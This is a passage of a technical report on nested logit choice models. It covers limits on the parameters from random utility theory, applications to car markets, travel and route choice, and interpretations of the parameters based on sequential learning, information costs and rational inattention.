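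A two-stage model with freely chosen parameters does allow this. Let j and k share nest g, and improve k slightly. The inclusive value of the nest rises by P(k|g) for each unit of improvement, and this raises log P(g) by beta1(1 − P(g)) times as much. Inside the nest, k takes choices away from j, and log P(j|g) falls by beta2 × P(k|g). Adding the two effects gives

[change in log P(j) per unit of u_k] = P(k|g) × [beta1(1 − P(g)) − beta2]

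The share of j rises exactly when beta1(1 − P(g)) is greater than beta2. Because 1 − P(g) is below one, this can happen only if beta1 is larger than beta2, and then it happens whenever the nest's probability, P(g), is small enough.

If beta1 = 4, beta2 = 1 and P(g) = 0.5, the left side is 2, which exceeds 1, so the share of j rises. For example, suppose a commuter either drives or walks to a bus stop served by two lines. Both lines are worth 0 and driving is worth 0.693, so the two nests are equally likely. The bus company then speeds up line 1.

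| Improvement in line 1 | Probability of going to the stop | Share of line 1 | Share of line 2 | Share of line 2 if beta1 were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.10 | 0.551 | 0.289 | 0.262 | 0.244 |
| 0.49 | 0.750 | 0.465 | 0.285 | 0.216 |
| 1.00 | 0.923 | 0.675 | 0.248 | 0.175 |

Faster service on line 1 also increases ridership on the unchanged line 2, because it brings more people to the stop and some of them take line 2. The gain peaks when three quarters of commuters choose the stop, because beta1(1 − P(g)) then equals beta2. Further improvements to line 1 take passengers from line 2 faster than they bring new ones to it.

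The pattern is plausible if people learn how full each bus is only when they reach the stop. The standard interpretation assumes that they know everything beforehand, which would make the pattern impossible.

### Trees that analysts discarded

An analyst of car sales could divide cars by size class and then by origin, or by origin and then by class. The order affects which cars count as close rivals, and so how much market power a manufacturer appears to have. According to Luparello, car-market studies have settled the order by dropping trees whose estimates fall outside the random-utility limit. One of these studies is Goldberg's *Product Differentiation and Oligopoly in International Markets* (1995), which models the American market using household survey data. Luparello also notes that Moshe Ben-Akiva and Steven Lerman, in their 1985 textbook on travel demand, rejected a decision tree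 for the same reason even though it fitted the data better.

A tree estimated for the European car market passed the test. *International Price Discrimination in the European Car Market* (Verboven, 1994) used 512 observations of car models sold in 1990 in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. The tree's three levels divide cars into six classes, such as medium and luxury, then into home and foreign makes within each class, and then into individual models. Consumers can also choose not to buy a new car.

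Economists in this field report nesting parameters, usually written sigma. With the first-stage beta set to 1, the sigma of each later stage is 1 minus 1/beta for that stage. In Verboven's main specification, the least-squares estimates of sigma are 0.192 for the choice between domestic and foreign cars and 0.770 for the choice of model, which give betas of 1.24 at the second stage and 4.35 at the third. The betas rise from each stage to the next, so the limit holds. Within a class, the implied correlation of tastes is 0.95 between two domestic cars and 0.35 between a domestic and a foreign car.

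These correlations matter for prices. If domestic cars of one class are close substitutes for each other and poor substitutes for imports, a firm with few domestic rivals, such as Fiat in Italy, can charge more at home. Verboven estimated that the average mark-up was about 14% of the price in Belgium, which had no domestic producer, and over a quarter in Italy, where quotas on Japanese cars also contributed.

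Verboven preferred estimates that use instrumental variables, since a car's unobserved quality affects both its price and its market share. In those estimates, the sigma for the split between home and foreign cars is close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.17. In two variants it is slightly negative, just outside the permitted range. The data firmly reject a single softmax, but they give little evidence on whether the second-stage beta is above or below 1. Keeping a tree when sigma is 0.02 and discarding it when sigma is −0.05 would therefore mean choosing on the basis of sampling noise here.

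Later work on European cars supports the use of nests. Grigolon and Verboven (2013), in *Nested logit or random coefficients logit?*, compared the nested logit with a model in which buyers differ in how much they care about a car's measured characteristics. They rejected both in favour of a model that combines nests with these differences between buyers, although all the models predicted similar price effects from mergers.

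The limit can worsen a model's fit, as data on Australian travel show. Heiss (2002), in *Specification(s) of Nested Logit Models*, reanalysed the choices of 210 non-business travellers between Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne, who could go by car, train, bus or plane. One tree puts train and bus in a public nest and plane and car in another. The estimated ratio beta1/beta2 is 0.545 for the public nest and 4.80 for the other. Heiss takes the second ratio as a sign that plane and car should not share a nest, and splits them.

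The split tree fits worse than the tree that Heiss set aside. Even its better version, which lets the effect of travel time differ between the public nest, the plane and the car, has a log-likelihood of −182.57, against −165.26 for the other tree. Both models have ten free parameters, so extra flexibility does not explain the gap. A strict believer in random utility should still prefer the split tree or look for a third tree. But an analyst who wants to know how these 210 people chose has reason to ask whether the ratio of 4.80 describes something real.

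### Two versions of the same name

Heiss was mainly concerned that many researchers do not know which of the two versions of the nested logit their software uses. One version fixes beta1 at 1 and estimates a beta2 for each nest. The other fixes beta2 at 1 in every nest and estimates a separate first-stage coefficient for each nest.

If all nests have the same ratio, the versions differ only in the unit of utility. If the ratios differ, the second version can conflict with random utility. Suppose the first-stage coefficients are 2 for nest A and 0.5 for nest B, and the utility of every option in both nests rises by 1. The log odds of A over B then rise by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. In a random utility model they would stay the same, because the differences in utility between options have not changed.

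The problem arises when the analyst assumes that some feature, such as an hour of travel, has the same effect on value in every nest. When each option has its own coefficients, they can absorb the differences in scale, and the two versions fit equally well. Heiss's estimates for the Australian travellers show both cases:

| Treatment of travel time | Parameter fixed at 1 | Ratio, train and bus | Ratio, plane and car | Log-likelihood |
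|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own coefficient for each mode | Either | 0.539 | 4.879 | −165.12 |
| Shared by car, train and bus | beta1 | 0.545 | 4.801 | −165.26 |
| Shared by car, train and bus | beta2 in every nest | 2.535 | 2.638 | −194.01 |

In the last row, the coefficients describe how similar the options in a nest are and also adjust the effect of an hour of travel from nest to nest. An analyst who saw only 2.535 and 2.638 would therefore wrongly conclude that the two nests are alike. In the version that fixes beta1, a test rejects equal ratios, with a statistic of 58 against a critical value of 3.84.

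Choices provide no information about beta2 in a nest with only one option. Yet when Heiss put plane and car each in a nest of its own, the version with beta2 fixed produced apparently precise ratios of 1.14 for the plane and 0.19 for the car. These ratios had nothing to do with similarity, since Heiss obtained exactly the same fit by letting the effect of travel time differ between nests.

Hypothesis tests can go wrong too. In the model with separate coefficients, Heiss tested whether an hour on the plane and an hour on the bus have the same effect on utility. Comparing the raw coefficients from the version with beta2 fixed gives a p-value of 0.135, which shows no clear difference. After each coefficient is rescaled by its nest's ratio, the p-value is below 0.0001. At the time, the standard command in the statistics package Stata estimated the version with beta2 fixed, and Heiss wrote a replacement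 that fixes beta1. Anyone who reads a published ratio as a comparison of rationality parameters needs to know which formula produced it.

### A looser limit for the data at hand

If beta1/beta2 is at most one, the model agrees with random utility for all possible values of the options. A weaker requirement is that it agree for the values that people in the data faced. Batley and Hess (2016), in *Testing for regularity and stochastic transitivity*, trace this idea to a remark by McFadden in 1981. A model with a ratio above one may agree with random utility over the range of the data, and a different formula could apply outside it. Axel Börsch-Supan worked out conditions for this weaker agreement in 1990, and Joseph Herriges and Catherine Kling corrected and extended them in 1996.

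For a nest of two options, the condition follows from the cross effect above. The share of j must not rise when k improves, so beta1(1 − P(g)) must not exceed beta2, or

beta1/beta2 ≤ 1/(1 − P(g))

The ratio can go up to 2 at P(g) = 0.5 and up to 20 at P(g) = 0.95, the figures that Batley and Hess report from Herriges and Kling. At P(g) = 0.1 the limit is only 1.11. The condition therefore gives a lot of room to nests that nearly everyone chooses and little to the rest. Heiss's ratio of 4.80 would meet it only for travellers who take the plane or the car with a probability of at least 0.79. The running example narrowly fails, because its ratio is 5 and the limit is 4.1 at nest A's probability of 0.757. Larger nests must meet further conditions.

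Local agreement can also be lost in forecasting. If a fuel tax makes a nest less popular, the limit falls, so a model that was consistent with random utility before the tax may not be afterwards.

Ratios above one are not rare. Batley and Hess list published examples from research on housing, travel and telephone use. The researchers accepted these ratios as a sign that options in different nests were closer substitutes than options in the same nest. Batley and Hess add their own example, from a 2010 survey of 387 people in the United Kingdom who commuted by bus or rail. Each person was shown ten sets of three journeys, described by time, fare, crowding, delays and a text-message service for delay information. One journey in each set was the person's usual one and the other two were hypothetical. Respondents marked the best and the worst journey in each set.

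Batley and Hess put the two hypothetical journeys in a nest. When they restricted the ratio to at most one, as many software packages do by default, the estimate was exactly one, which reduced the model to a single softmax. Without the restriction, the estimate was 1.74, and the log-likelihood rose from −5,724.1 to −5,640.9. The likelihood-ratio statistic of 167 overstates the evidence somewhat, because it treats each person's twenty answers as independent. In a test that allows for the repetition, the ratio is still 8.6 standard errors above one.

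If the choice is treated as two stages, these commuters were only 0.57 times as sensitive to differences between the two hypothetical journeys as to differences between those journeys and their usual one. This may be because a familiar journey is easier to judge against, but the survey did not test that. Removing the restriction hardly changed the estimated value that commuters placed on time and comfort, but it increased the predicted loss of passengers from a 10% fare rise on the usual journey.

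Batley and Hess also simulated choices between a car and two rail journeys, with true ratios from 1 to 3. The restriction would leave a single softmax, which overestimated how much travellers would pay to save time and underestimated their response to cost. Both errors grew with the true ratio.

### Tastes that arrive in stages

The local conditions still rest on the assumption that people know all their tastes from the start. Luparello drops this assumption, which removes the limit on the ratio entirely. In 1973, Ben-Akiva had similarly interpreted a ratio other than one as evidence of sequential choice, but he assumed a softmax at each stage without deriving it. In a 1987 study of telephone service, Kenneth Train, McFadden and Ben-Akiva remarked that a ratio above one might reflect dynamics that random utility models leave out. Discounting cannot explain a ratio above one, because it can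 only lower the ratio.

The full model adds a stage to the two-stage sequence from the start of the report. Luparello's buyer picks a group of cars, then a subgroup, then a car, or buys nothing. The buyer values a car at its average value u_j plus three random terms, one each for the group, the subgroup and the car. The terms are independent and follow Gumbel distributions with parameters beta1, beta2 and beta3. As before, the buyer learns the terms for each stage only on reaching it, and maximises expected utility given what they know so far.

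The proof works backwards from the last choice. At each stage it uses the known results that independent Gumbel terms produce softmax choice and make the inclusive value equal to the expected value of the best option.

- At the last stage, the group and subgroup terms are the same for every car still available, so they cancel. The buyer takes the car with the highest u_j plus its own term. This gives a softmax with parameter beta3. Before seeing the car terms, the buyer expects the best car in subgroup h to be worth I_h = (1/beta3) log [sum over cars of exp(beta3 u_j)].
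- One stage earlier, the group term cancels. The buyer compares the subgroups by I_h plus the subgroup term, which gives a softmax with parameter beta2. The expected value of the best subgroup is I_g = (1/beta2) log [sum over subgroups of exp(beta2 I_h)].
- At the first stage, the buyer compares the groups by I_g plus the group term, with a fixed value of zero plus a random term for buying nothing. This gives a softmax with parameter beta1.

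Multiplying the three probabilities gives the nested logit, and the same step extends to any number of levels. In the notation of the car studies, the result holds whenever every nesting parameter sigma is below one. This condition requires only that each stage's beta be positive, so the betas can come in any order, whereas random utility requires beta1 ≤ beta2 ≤ beta3.

The difference arises because the static buyer adds up all the random terms before choosing. For the formulas to hold, the sum of a nest's term and an option's term must be a Gumbel variable at least as spread out as the option's term alone. The sequential buyer averages over the option terms before choosing a nest, so the two terms never have to form a single variable, and their relative size is unrestricted.

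Much of the applied toolkit carries over unchanged. Researchers often estimate these models from market shares, with an equation that is linear in the nesting parameters. With beta1 = 1 and P(0) for the share of people who buy nothing, it is

log [P(j)/P(0)] = u_j + (1 − 1/beta3) log P(j|h) + (1 − 1/beta2) log P(h|g)

Luparello shows that the sequential buyer satisfies the same equation, so an estimate discarded for breaking the limit can be used unchanged, with a new interpretation. The buyer's expected utility before the first choice is also the usual inclusive value of the whole tree, so economists can still use their existing formula to calculate the benefit of a price cut or a new product.

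The cross effect of the two bus lines can now be explained without assuming that anyone is confused. A price cut on one car draws buyers into its subgroup before they have seen the cars, and some then find they prefer another car there. This can raise the other car's share when beta3 is below beta2 and the subgroup has a small enough share of its group. A price cut can also raise the share of a car in another subgroup of the same group, but only when beta2 is below beta1.

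In an earlier technical note, *Two Level Nested and Sequential Logit*, Luparello (2025) compared the static and sequential derivations and what the parameters mean in each. The parameters describe how strongly tastes are correlated within a nest in the static model, and how much the buyer still has to learn at each stage in the sequential model. A ratio beta1/beta2 of 5 means that what people discover inside a nest varies five times as much as what they knew about the nests beforehand. For example, a diner may have only a mild preference between two streets and then react strongly to the menus on the doors.

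This chooser always picks the best option given what they know, even with beta1 = 5 and beta2 = 1. Unequal rationality parameters are therefore not evidence of bounded rationality, and a low beta2 does not show that someone grew careless after the first stage. The name "rationality parameter" is misleading here, since the differences in beta come entirely from when the chooser learns about their own tastes and how much they learn.

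When beta1 ≤ beta2 ≤ beta3, the static and sequential models predict the same final choices from every menu, so varying the menus does not help distinguish them. Economists have a test for detecting shoppers who consider only some of the products on offer, but it does not help either. It looks for asymmetry, such as the price of one car affecting the sales of another more than the reverse. Luparello's buyer considers only the cars in the chosen subgroup, but the effects of improving one car on the share of another are still symmetric.

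Outside that range, choices can be evidence against the static account. If faster service on one bus line brought new passengers to the other, a sequential model could explain it, but no random utility model in which people know everything in advance could. Inside the range, Luparello points to data on when people learn their tastes. Experimenters could tell travellers about the buses before they decide whether to walk to the stop. This would sometimes change the choices of people who normally find out at the stop, but not of people who already knew everything.

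### Choosing a route one road at a time

Drivers on a road network face many more than two stages. The recursive logit treats a route as a series of choices at junctions, where the driver picks the next stretch of road, or link, by a softmax over its immediate cost plus the value of continuing from its far end. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) describes the recursive logit as a special case of the models economists use for decisions made over time. With the same beta at every junction, it is equivalent to a single softmax over all possible routes, so it has the same problem with similar options and treats two routes that differ only in their last hundred metres as fully separate alternatives.

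Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, gave each link its own beta. Write v(a|k) for the immediate value of taking link a after link k, usually a negative number because travel takes time. The value of continuing from the end of link k is

V(k) = (1/beta_k) log [sum over next links a of exp(beta_k (v(a|k) + V(a)))]

and V is zero at the destination. This is the recursion for a tree with many stages, with a payoff added at each step. If the routes form a tree, the model is an ordinary nested logit. Mai and colleagues show this on a small network where six routes divide into two groups of three, with a beta of 1 at the first choice and betas of 2 and 1.25 within the groups. Removing the most popular route raises the probability of the other two in its group by 151% and of the three in the other group by 93%. A single softmax would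 raise all five by the same 81%.

Real road networks contain loops, which make the model slow to compute when the betas differ. With a common beta, the values V solve a system of linear equations. With different betas the equations are no longer linear, and the computer has to solve them again for every set of parameters it tries. Mai and colleagues start from the solution with a common beta and improve it step by step, which takes about 100 rounds, compared with about 200 from a cruder starting point. A solution may not exist. Every extra route raises the inclusive value, even one that goes round in circles, so if travelling along a road lowers utility too little relative to the noise, the value of driving on grows without bound.

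The data come from Borlänge, Sweden, whose road network has 3,077 junctions and 7,459 links. The sample has 1,832 car trips to 466 destinations, with more than 37,000 link choices. This is too little data to estimate a separate beta for each link, so Mai and colleagues made a link's beta depend on its travel time, the number of links leading out of it, and a measure of its expected traffic. The new model therefore has three more parameters than the old one.

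| Model | Log-likelihood, common beta | Log-likelihood, varying beta | Held-out error, common beta | Held-out error, varying beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without correction for overlap | −6,303.9 | −6,187.9 | 3.392 | 3.336 |
| With correction for overlap | −6,045.6 | −5,952.0 | 3.252 | 3.204 |

The correction for overlap, an older remedy, adjusts the value of each link for the traffic expected on it. Likelihood-ratio statistics for the varying beta are 232 without the correction and 187 with it, where 7.8 would be significant for three parameters. Mai and colleagues measured held-out error by repeatedly estimating each model on 80% of the trips and averaging minus the log probability it gave to the remaining routes. Without the correction, the varying beta lowers this error by 0.056, which means that the route a driver actually took gets a probability about 6% higher on average. With the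 correction, the gain is about 5%.

Letting beta vary therefore improves the model, but only modestly. The overlap correction alone adds one parameter and raises the log-likelihood by 258, more than twice as much as the three parameters for beta do. The held-out trips come from the same streets as the rest, so the test does not show how well the estimated betas would predict routes after a road closure or in another town.

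Drivers are more predictable at larger junctions. Each additional outgoing link raises beta by about 10%, and links with heavier expected traffic also have higher betas. Drivers may pay more attention there, or they may have fewer private reasons to prefer one exit over another, and the route data fit either explanation.

The ratio of the earlier beta to the later one averages 1.03 from one link to the next, and is above one about as often as below. About half of these values would be invalid in a static nested logit. Mai and colleagues could keep them because the driver in their model learns the random terms for the next links only on reaching the junction, much as Luparello's buyer learns about cars.

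Mai (2015) later extended the method in *Recursive Network MEV Model for Route Choice Analysis*, replacing the softmax at each junction with a choice rule that allows travellers' hidden tastes for the outgoing links to be correlated. Models of attackers who cross a network build on the same recursion. *Network-based Representations and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models for Multiple Discrete Choice Analysis* (2023) applies the recursion to people who choose several items at once. Each possible basket becomes a path through an artificial network, and letting beta vary from node to node allows baskets with overlapping paths to have correlated values.

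## Decision trees with a separate thinking cost at each node

Luparello's car buyer and the drivers in Borlänge choose unpredictably because they learn their own tastes along the way. Another line of work assumes that tastes are settled and that thinking has a cost. The chooser starts from a default behaviour, given by the probabilities Q(j) of taking each option j out of habit or by guessing. Thinking shifts probability from the default towards better options, and a bigger shift has a higher cost. In this account, a high beta means that the cost of thinking is low.

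### Beta as an exchange rate

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, describe a chooser who sets the probabilities P(j) to maximise

[sum of P(j) u_j] − (1/beta) × [sum of P(j) log(P(j)/Q(j))]

The first sum is expected utility. The second, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much information it takes to turn Q into P. It is zero when the chooser simply follows the default. Since 1/beta is the price of a unit of information in units of utility, beta is the exchange rate between the two. The best probabilities are

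P(j) = Q(j) exp(beta u_j) / [sum over k of Q(k) exp(beta u_k)]

This is the softmax rule with a head start for habitual options. If the default is uniform, Q cancels and the ordinary softmax remains.

The logarithm in the cost follows from three assumptions in Ortega and Braun (2012), *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*. The cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities depends only on the probability of what remains, is the same whether the narrowing takes one step or two, and is higher when what remains is less probable. The only cost function that satisfies all three is −(1/beta) log p, where p is the probability of what remains, so singling out one possibility in eight costs three times as much as singling out one in two. The assumptions don't determine beta. Ortega and Braun compare a coin, a door and a train, each of which can be in one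 of two positions. Setting any of them fixes the same amount of information, but turning a train around takes far more work than turning a coin over. By analogy, a unit of information could cost more at one stage of a decision than at another.

### What the default does to the value of a nest

Substituting the best probabilities back into the objective gives the value of facing the choice:

V = (1/beta) log [sum over k of Q(k) exp(beta u_k)]

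With a uniform default over n options, every Q(k) is 1/n, and V is the inclusive value minus (log n)/beta. In the running example, nest A holds options worth 2 and 0, and beta2 is 1, so its inclusive value is 2.127 and V is 1.434. The noisy choice yields 1.762 on average, and V is lower than this by 0.328, the thinking cost of doing better than a uniformly random choice.

| beta2 | Probability of the option worth 2 | Inclusive value | Value with a uniform default |
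|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 7.98 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 2.13 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 2.00 | 1.86 |

Both models give the same choice probabilities within the nest, but they give it different values, and the difference is largest when beta2 is low. A near-random chooser gets about 1 from this nest, which is close to the value with a default.

As a result, the first-stage probability of choosing A over B, which is worth 1.9, drops from 0.757 to 0.089, with beta1 = 5 and a default of one half for each nest. This is lower than the 0.334 given by the mean-value rule because the chooser now accounts for the effort of choosing within A as well as the mistakes made there.

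In this model, a larger menu does not in itself raise a nest's value. A nest of ten identical buses has the same value as a nest of one, and adding a useless option lowers the value because the chooser must make an effort to avoid it. The penalty of kappa log n used in route choice modelling has the same effect when kappa equals 1/beta.

The default can also have the same effect as a second rationality parameter. Suppose a commuter's habit is to split evenly between bus and train, and then between red and blue buses. If all three are equally good, the train keeps its share of one half even with the same beta at both stages. The cost model also reproduces the plain nested logit if the default probability of each nest is proportional to n^(beta1/beta2). In the running example, that default favors A over B by 32 to 1. IIA can therefore fail because of habits as well as differing betas. Data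 from one menu can't separate a habit from a preference either, since multiplying Q(j) by c has the same effect on choices as adding log(c)/beta to u_j.

### From one beta to many

Suppose the chooser has one utility function over whole paths through a tree, and one price for information. The probability of a path is the probability of the nest times the probability of the option within it, so the cost of a path splits into two terms:

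(1/beta) log(P(g)/Q(g)) + (1/beta) log(P(j|g)/Q(j|g))

The same 1/beta multiplies both, and every node has the same beta. Ortega and Braun take this to mean that the chooser uses equal resources at every node. Strictly, only the penalty per unit of information is equal. The amount of information the chooser uses can differ between nodes, and it is zero where all the options are equally good.

Their way around this is a theorem about changing the temperature, the physicists' name for 1/beta. Take a choice with parameter beta, and replace the parameter by beta'. The chooser behaves as before if each value u_j becomes

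v_j = u_j − (1/beta − 1/beta') log(P(j)/Q(j))

In nest A, changing beta from 1 to 5 turns the values 2 and 0 into 1.547 and 1.147. The gap between them shrinks to a fifth of its size, which exactly offsets the higher beta, and the value of the nest stays at 1.434. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes the change as a rescaling around the nest's value.

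To build a tree with different betas, Ortega and Braun start from a single choice among whole paths with one beta. They apply the theorem at each node, giving the node the beta they want and adjusting the rewards along its branches to compensate. The chooser's total objective stays the same, but is now written as a sum of rewards minus the information used at each node, with a separate weight for each node. An analyst can then start directly from rewards and betas of this kind.

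The construction also works in reverse. Ortega and colleagues point out that any tree with non-zero betas is equivalent to one with any other non-zero betas, provided the rewards change to match. The adjusted rewards depend on the choice probabilities, so the equivalence holds for only one menu at a time, and separate betas remain meaningful. If the worse option is removed from nest A, the original nest is worth 2, which is more than B's 1.9, but the nest with adjusted rewards is worth only 1.547. The two models predicted identical choices before the removal, but their rankings of the nests now differ. As with the plain nested logit, an analyst who does not know the rewards needs several menus and has to assume that the rewards stay the same across them.

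### One equation for choice, chance and opponents

With a beta for each node s, the value of the tree follows from working backwards. Write R(x|s) for the immediate reward of taking branch x at node s, and sx for the node it leads to. Then

V(s) = (1/beta_s) log [sum over x of Q(x|s) exp(beta_s (R(x|s) + V(sx)))]

Ortega and Braun call this the generalised optimality equation. Apart from Q, it is the recursion that Mai and colleagues used for drivers. Its limits are familiar rules from decision theory and game-playing programs:

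- As beta_s goes to infinity, V(s) becomes the value of the best branch. This is the fully rational chooser.
- As beta_s goes to zero, V(s) becomes the average over branches, weighted by Q. This describes a roll of the dice, with Q as the odds.
- As beta_s goes to minus infinity, V(s) becomes the value of the worst branch. This describes the move of an opponent who wants the chooser to lose.

In nest A, the three limits are 2, 1 and 0. The average of 1 weights the options by their default probabilities, so it differs from the mean-value rule's 1.762, which uses the person's actual choice probabilities. The plain inclusive value has no finite limit as beta approaches zero, because its bonus for extra options, (log n)/beta, grows without bound.

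A backgammon program can therefore use one formula throughout, with a very high beta for its own moves, zero for the dice and a very negative beta for the opponent. A weak opponent gets a negative beta closer to zero. At nodes the chooser doesn't control, beta describes how far they expect the outcome to go for or against them, rather than how rational they are.

Ortega and colleagues apply this idea to the economist Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle. People bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two boxes, each holding a total of 100 black and white balls. One box is known to hold 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. Many people prefer the known box whichever colour wins, which no single belief about the unknown box can justify. In the tree, a negative beta at the node that settles the unknown mix produces this preference. Suppose winning is worth 1, all 101 possible mixes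 are equally likely by default, and beta is −5 at that node. A bet on either colour is then worth 0.32 with the unknown box and 0.5 with the known one.

### Beta as a number of samples

Ortega and Braun also interpret beta as an amount of search, in which a person draws an option at random beta times and keeps the best one. They prove that the resulting choice probabilities differ from softmax by an amount that shrinks exponentially as beta grows. This is a weak result, since both rules settle on the best option when beta is large and may disagree a good deal at smaller values. With two options, three draws miss the better one 12.5% of the time, regardless of how much better it is. Softmax with a beta of 3 misses it 0.25% of the time if the options are worth 2 and 0, and more often if they are closer in value.

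Rejection sampling, a procedure in the 2015 paper, matches softmax exactly. The chooser draws an option from the default and accepts it with probability exp(beta(u_j − u*)), where u* is the value of the best option, and otherwise draws again. A higher beta makes the chooser more likely to reject any option worse than the best. Ortega and colleagues tried this on a million options whose values are the squares of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The expected number of draws is about 19 with a beta of 10 and about 199 with a beta of 100, and it would be practically the same for a billion options with the same spread of values. In this case the amount of search is proportional to beta, but in nest A the expected number of draws never exceeds two, no matter how high beta is. The chooser also needs to know in advance the value of the best option, or at least a value that no option exceeds.

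When the procedure is applied to a tree, beta1/beta2 is the number of draws in a row that the chooser must accept from a nest after proposing it from the default. One rejection sends them back to the beginning. With beta1 = 5 and beta2 = 1, the chooser must accept five draws. Each draw from nest A passes with probability 0.568, so all five pass with probability 0.059. For nest B, all five pass with probability 0.607. The odds of A over B are the ratio of these two probabilities, 0.097, which gives the probability of 0.089 found above. If beta1/beta2 is below one, the chooser forgives some rejections.

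### Where the default comes from

The default has been given so far, but Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, let the chooser pick the best single default for a whole range of situations. This default is the chooser's average behaviour across those situations. A person who buys coffee on nine mornings out of ten should start with a 90% chance of buying it and think only about when to depart from that default. If the values never changed, the best default would be to take the best option every time, without thinking. Choices therefore remain noisy only because the chooser doesn't know which situation they are in.

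With this default, the average cost of thinking is the mutual information between situation and choice, which is how much an observer would learn about the situation from seeing the choice. Economists had arrived at the same cost in the theory of rational inattention, in which people decide how much to learn about their options before choosing. Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* shows that these people follow a logit rule that depends on their prior beliefs as well as the actual payoffs.

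*Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2016) extends the theory to repeated choices and finds that it fits choice data exactly as well as a dynamic logit does. But the two models predict different behavior when circumstances change, which gives a way to tell inattention from taste. In the inattention model the default adapts, so if an unreliable bus becomes reliable, an inattentive commuter gradually stops checking whether it has come.

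### Nested logit from the price of information

Mutual information charges the same price for everything the chooser learns, so it leads to a single beta. To obtain the nested logit, *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* replaces it with a more general cost. In the notation used here, the cost for two stages is

(1/beta1) × [information in the choice of nest] + (1/beta2) × [information in the choice within the nest]

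The resulting probabilities are the same as those of Ortega and Braun's two-stage tree, with average behaviour as the default at each stage. They take the form of a nested logit whose values include a bonus for options that are often good. The derivation allows ratios beta1/beta2 up to one, so telling options apart within a nest is never harder than telling nests apart. The proposed reason is that learning about one option also gives information about similar ones. For example, a shopper who inspects the carrots learns something about how fresh the other vegetables are.

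In the paper's numerical example, a chooser faces five options with independent values between 0 and 1. Options 1 to 3 form one nest, and options 4 and 5 form another.

| | Average probability, options 1–3 | Average probability, options 4–5 | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| beta1 = 1, beta2 = 1 | 0.200 each | 0.200 each | 28.3% |
| beta1 = 1, beta2 = 2 | 0.221 each | 0.169 each | 35.5% |

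All five options are equally good on average, but the chooser in the second row favours the larger nest, where the easier comparisons cover three options instead of two. This chooser also finds the best option more often. That isn't evidence that nesting helps people choose, because the second chooser's thinking cost is half as high within nests and no higher between them, which would improve their choices in any case.

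A more basic objection to this derivation is that costs of this family need not satisfy the requirement that a more informative source never cost less, as Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025) note in *Modeling information acquisition*. In the two-stage case, suppose someone learns which of two equally likely situations holds and takes a different option in each. If the options are in different nests, the cost is 0.693 when beta1 = 1. If they share a nest, it is 0.347 when beta2 = 2. The person learns the same thing in both cases, so the cost depends on what they do with the knowledge. It is therefore easier to interpret as the effort of selecting an action than as the cost of acquiring information.

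Bloedel and colleagues propose a cost that avoids the problem by grouping the possible situations instead of the options. The chooser first learns which group contains the true situation, then learns about the situations within that group. The resulting behaviour is related to the nested logit but does not always match it.

Ilinov and Matveenko (2024), in *Sequential Nested RI model*, keep the groups of options but have the person learn about them in stages. For example, a person deciding whether to take a holiday first checks the general level of air fares, and stays at home if it is high. Otherwise they fix the dates and compare two airlines. Each flight's value is the sum of a part common to both flights and a part of its own, and the two steps have separate information costs, 1/beta1 and 1/beta2. The best strategy looks like a nested logit because the person chooses first between flying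 and staying at home, and then between airlines.

The first step differs from nested logit only in that the person has not yet looked at the individual airlines, so they value flying by what they expect to find rather than by the actual fares. If one airline offers an unannounced discount, it takes passengers from the other airline but, unlike in a plain nested logit, does not attract anyone who would otherwise have stayed home.

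Ilinov and Matveenko generated artificial choices from their model and fitted a simple nested logit to them. The fit was usually poor, and the estimates put both the similarity of the flights and the effect of value too high or too low. But when both information costs were moderate and the flights looked alike in advance, the nested logit recovered the effect of value and predicted average behaviour very well. In that case people's mistakes about the two flights are symmetric, as a nested logit assumes. A good fit therefore doesn't show that people value a nest by its inclusive value. Ilinov and Matveenko consider their payoff structure ad hoc and think their model has too many parameters.

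### Which stage is noisier

None of these theories predicts whether beta1 or beta2 should be larger. Ortega and Braun, Ilinov and Matveenko, and Luparello all allow either order. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* imposes beta1 ≤ beta2, but it takes this restriction from random utility theory, and the spillover story is an interpretation added afterwards. Gottwald and Braun offer a reason for the betas to differ, since their stages can be different members of an organisation, such as a manager who picks a specialist and the specialist who does the job, but each member's limit is still an input to the calculation.

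In Gottwald and Braun's derivation, beta comes from a limit on how much information the chooser can process. If one limit covers the whole decision and the chooser can divide it freely between stages, the best division makes an extra unit of information equally valuable at both stages, so beta1 equals beta2. The betas differ only if something prevents the chooser from moving effort between stages, such as a separate deadline for each. For example, a person who has ten seconds to pick a restaurant and ten minutes to pick a dish can't use the menu time to choose the restaurant.

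A fixed limit on information at each stage predicts a different response to higher stakes than a fixed cost per unit of information does. Suppose the chooser in nest A can use at most 0.328 units of information, and the stakes double, so that the options are worth 4 and 0. With a fixed unit cost, the chooser thinks harder and picks the better option with probability 0.982 instead of 0.881. With a fixed limit, the probability stays at 0.881, and an analyst who divides the log odds by the new difference in value finds that beta2 has fallen from 1 to 0.5. If two stages had equal limits but different stakes, the stage with higher stakes would therefore have the lower beta. Bloedel and colleagues report that people in perceptual experiments often respond less to rewards than a fixed unit cost for mutual information predicts, which is closer to what a fixed limit predicts.

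## The two-step task in psychology experiments

Theories of costly thinking allow either stage of a decision to be the noisier one, so only data can settle which it is. The two-step task, a standard psychology experiment, provides relevant data. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed it to find out whether people plan ahead or just repeat choices that were rewarded, and their model of the choices has a separate rationality parameter for each stage. The participants all want the same coins, so hidden differences in taste are a less likely source of noise than in travel or car buying.

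### A choice, a chance event and another choice

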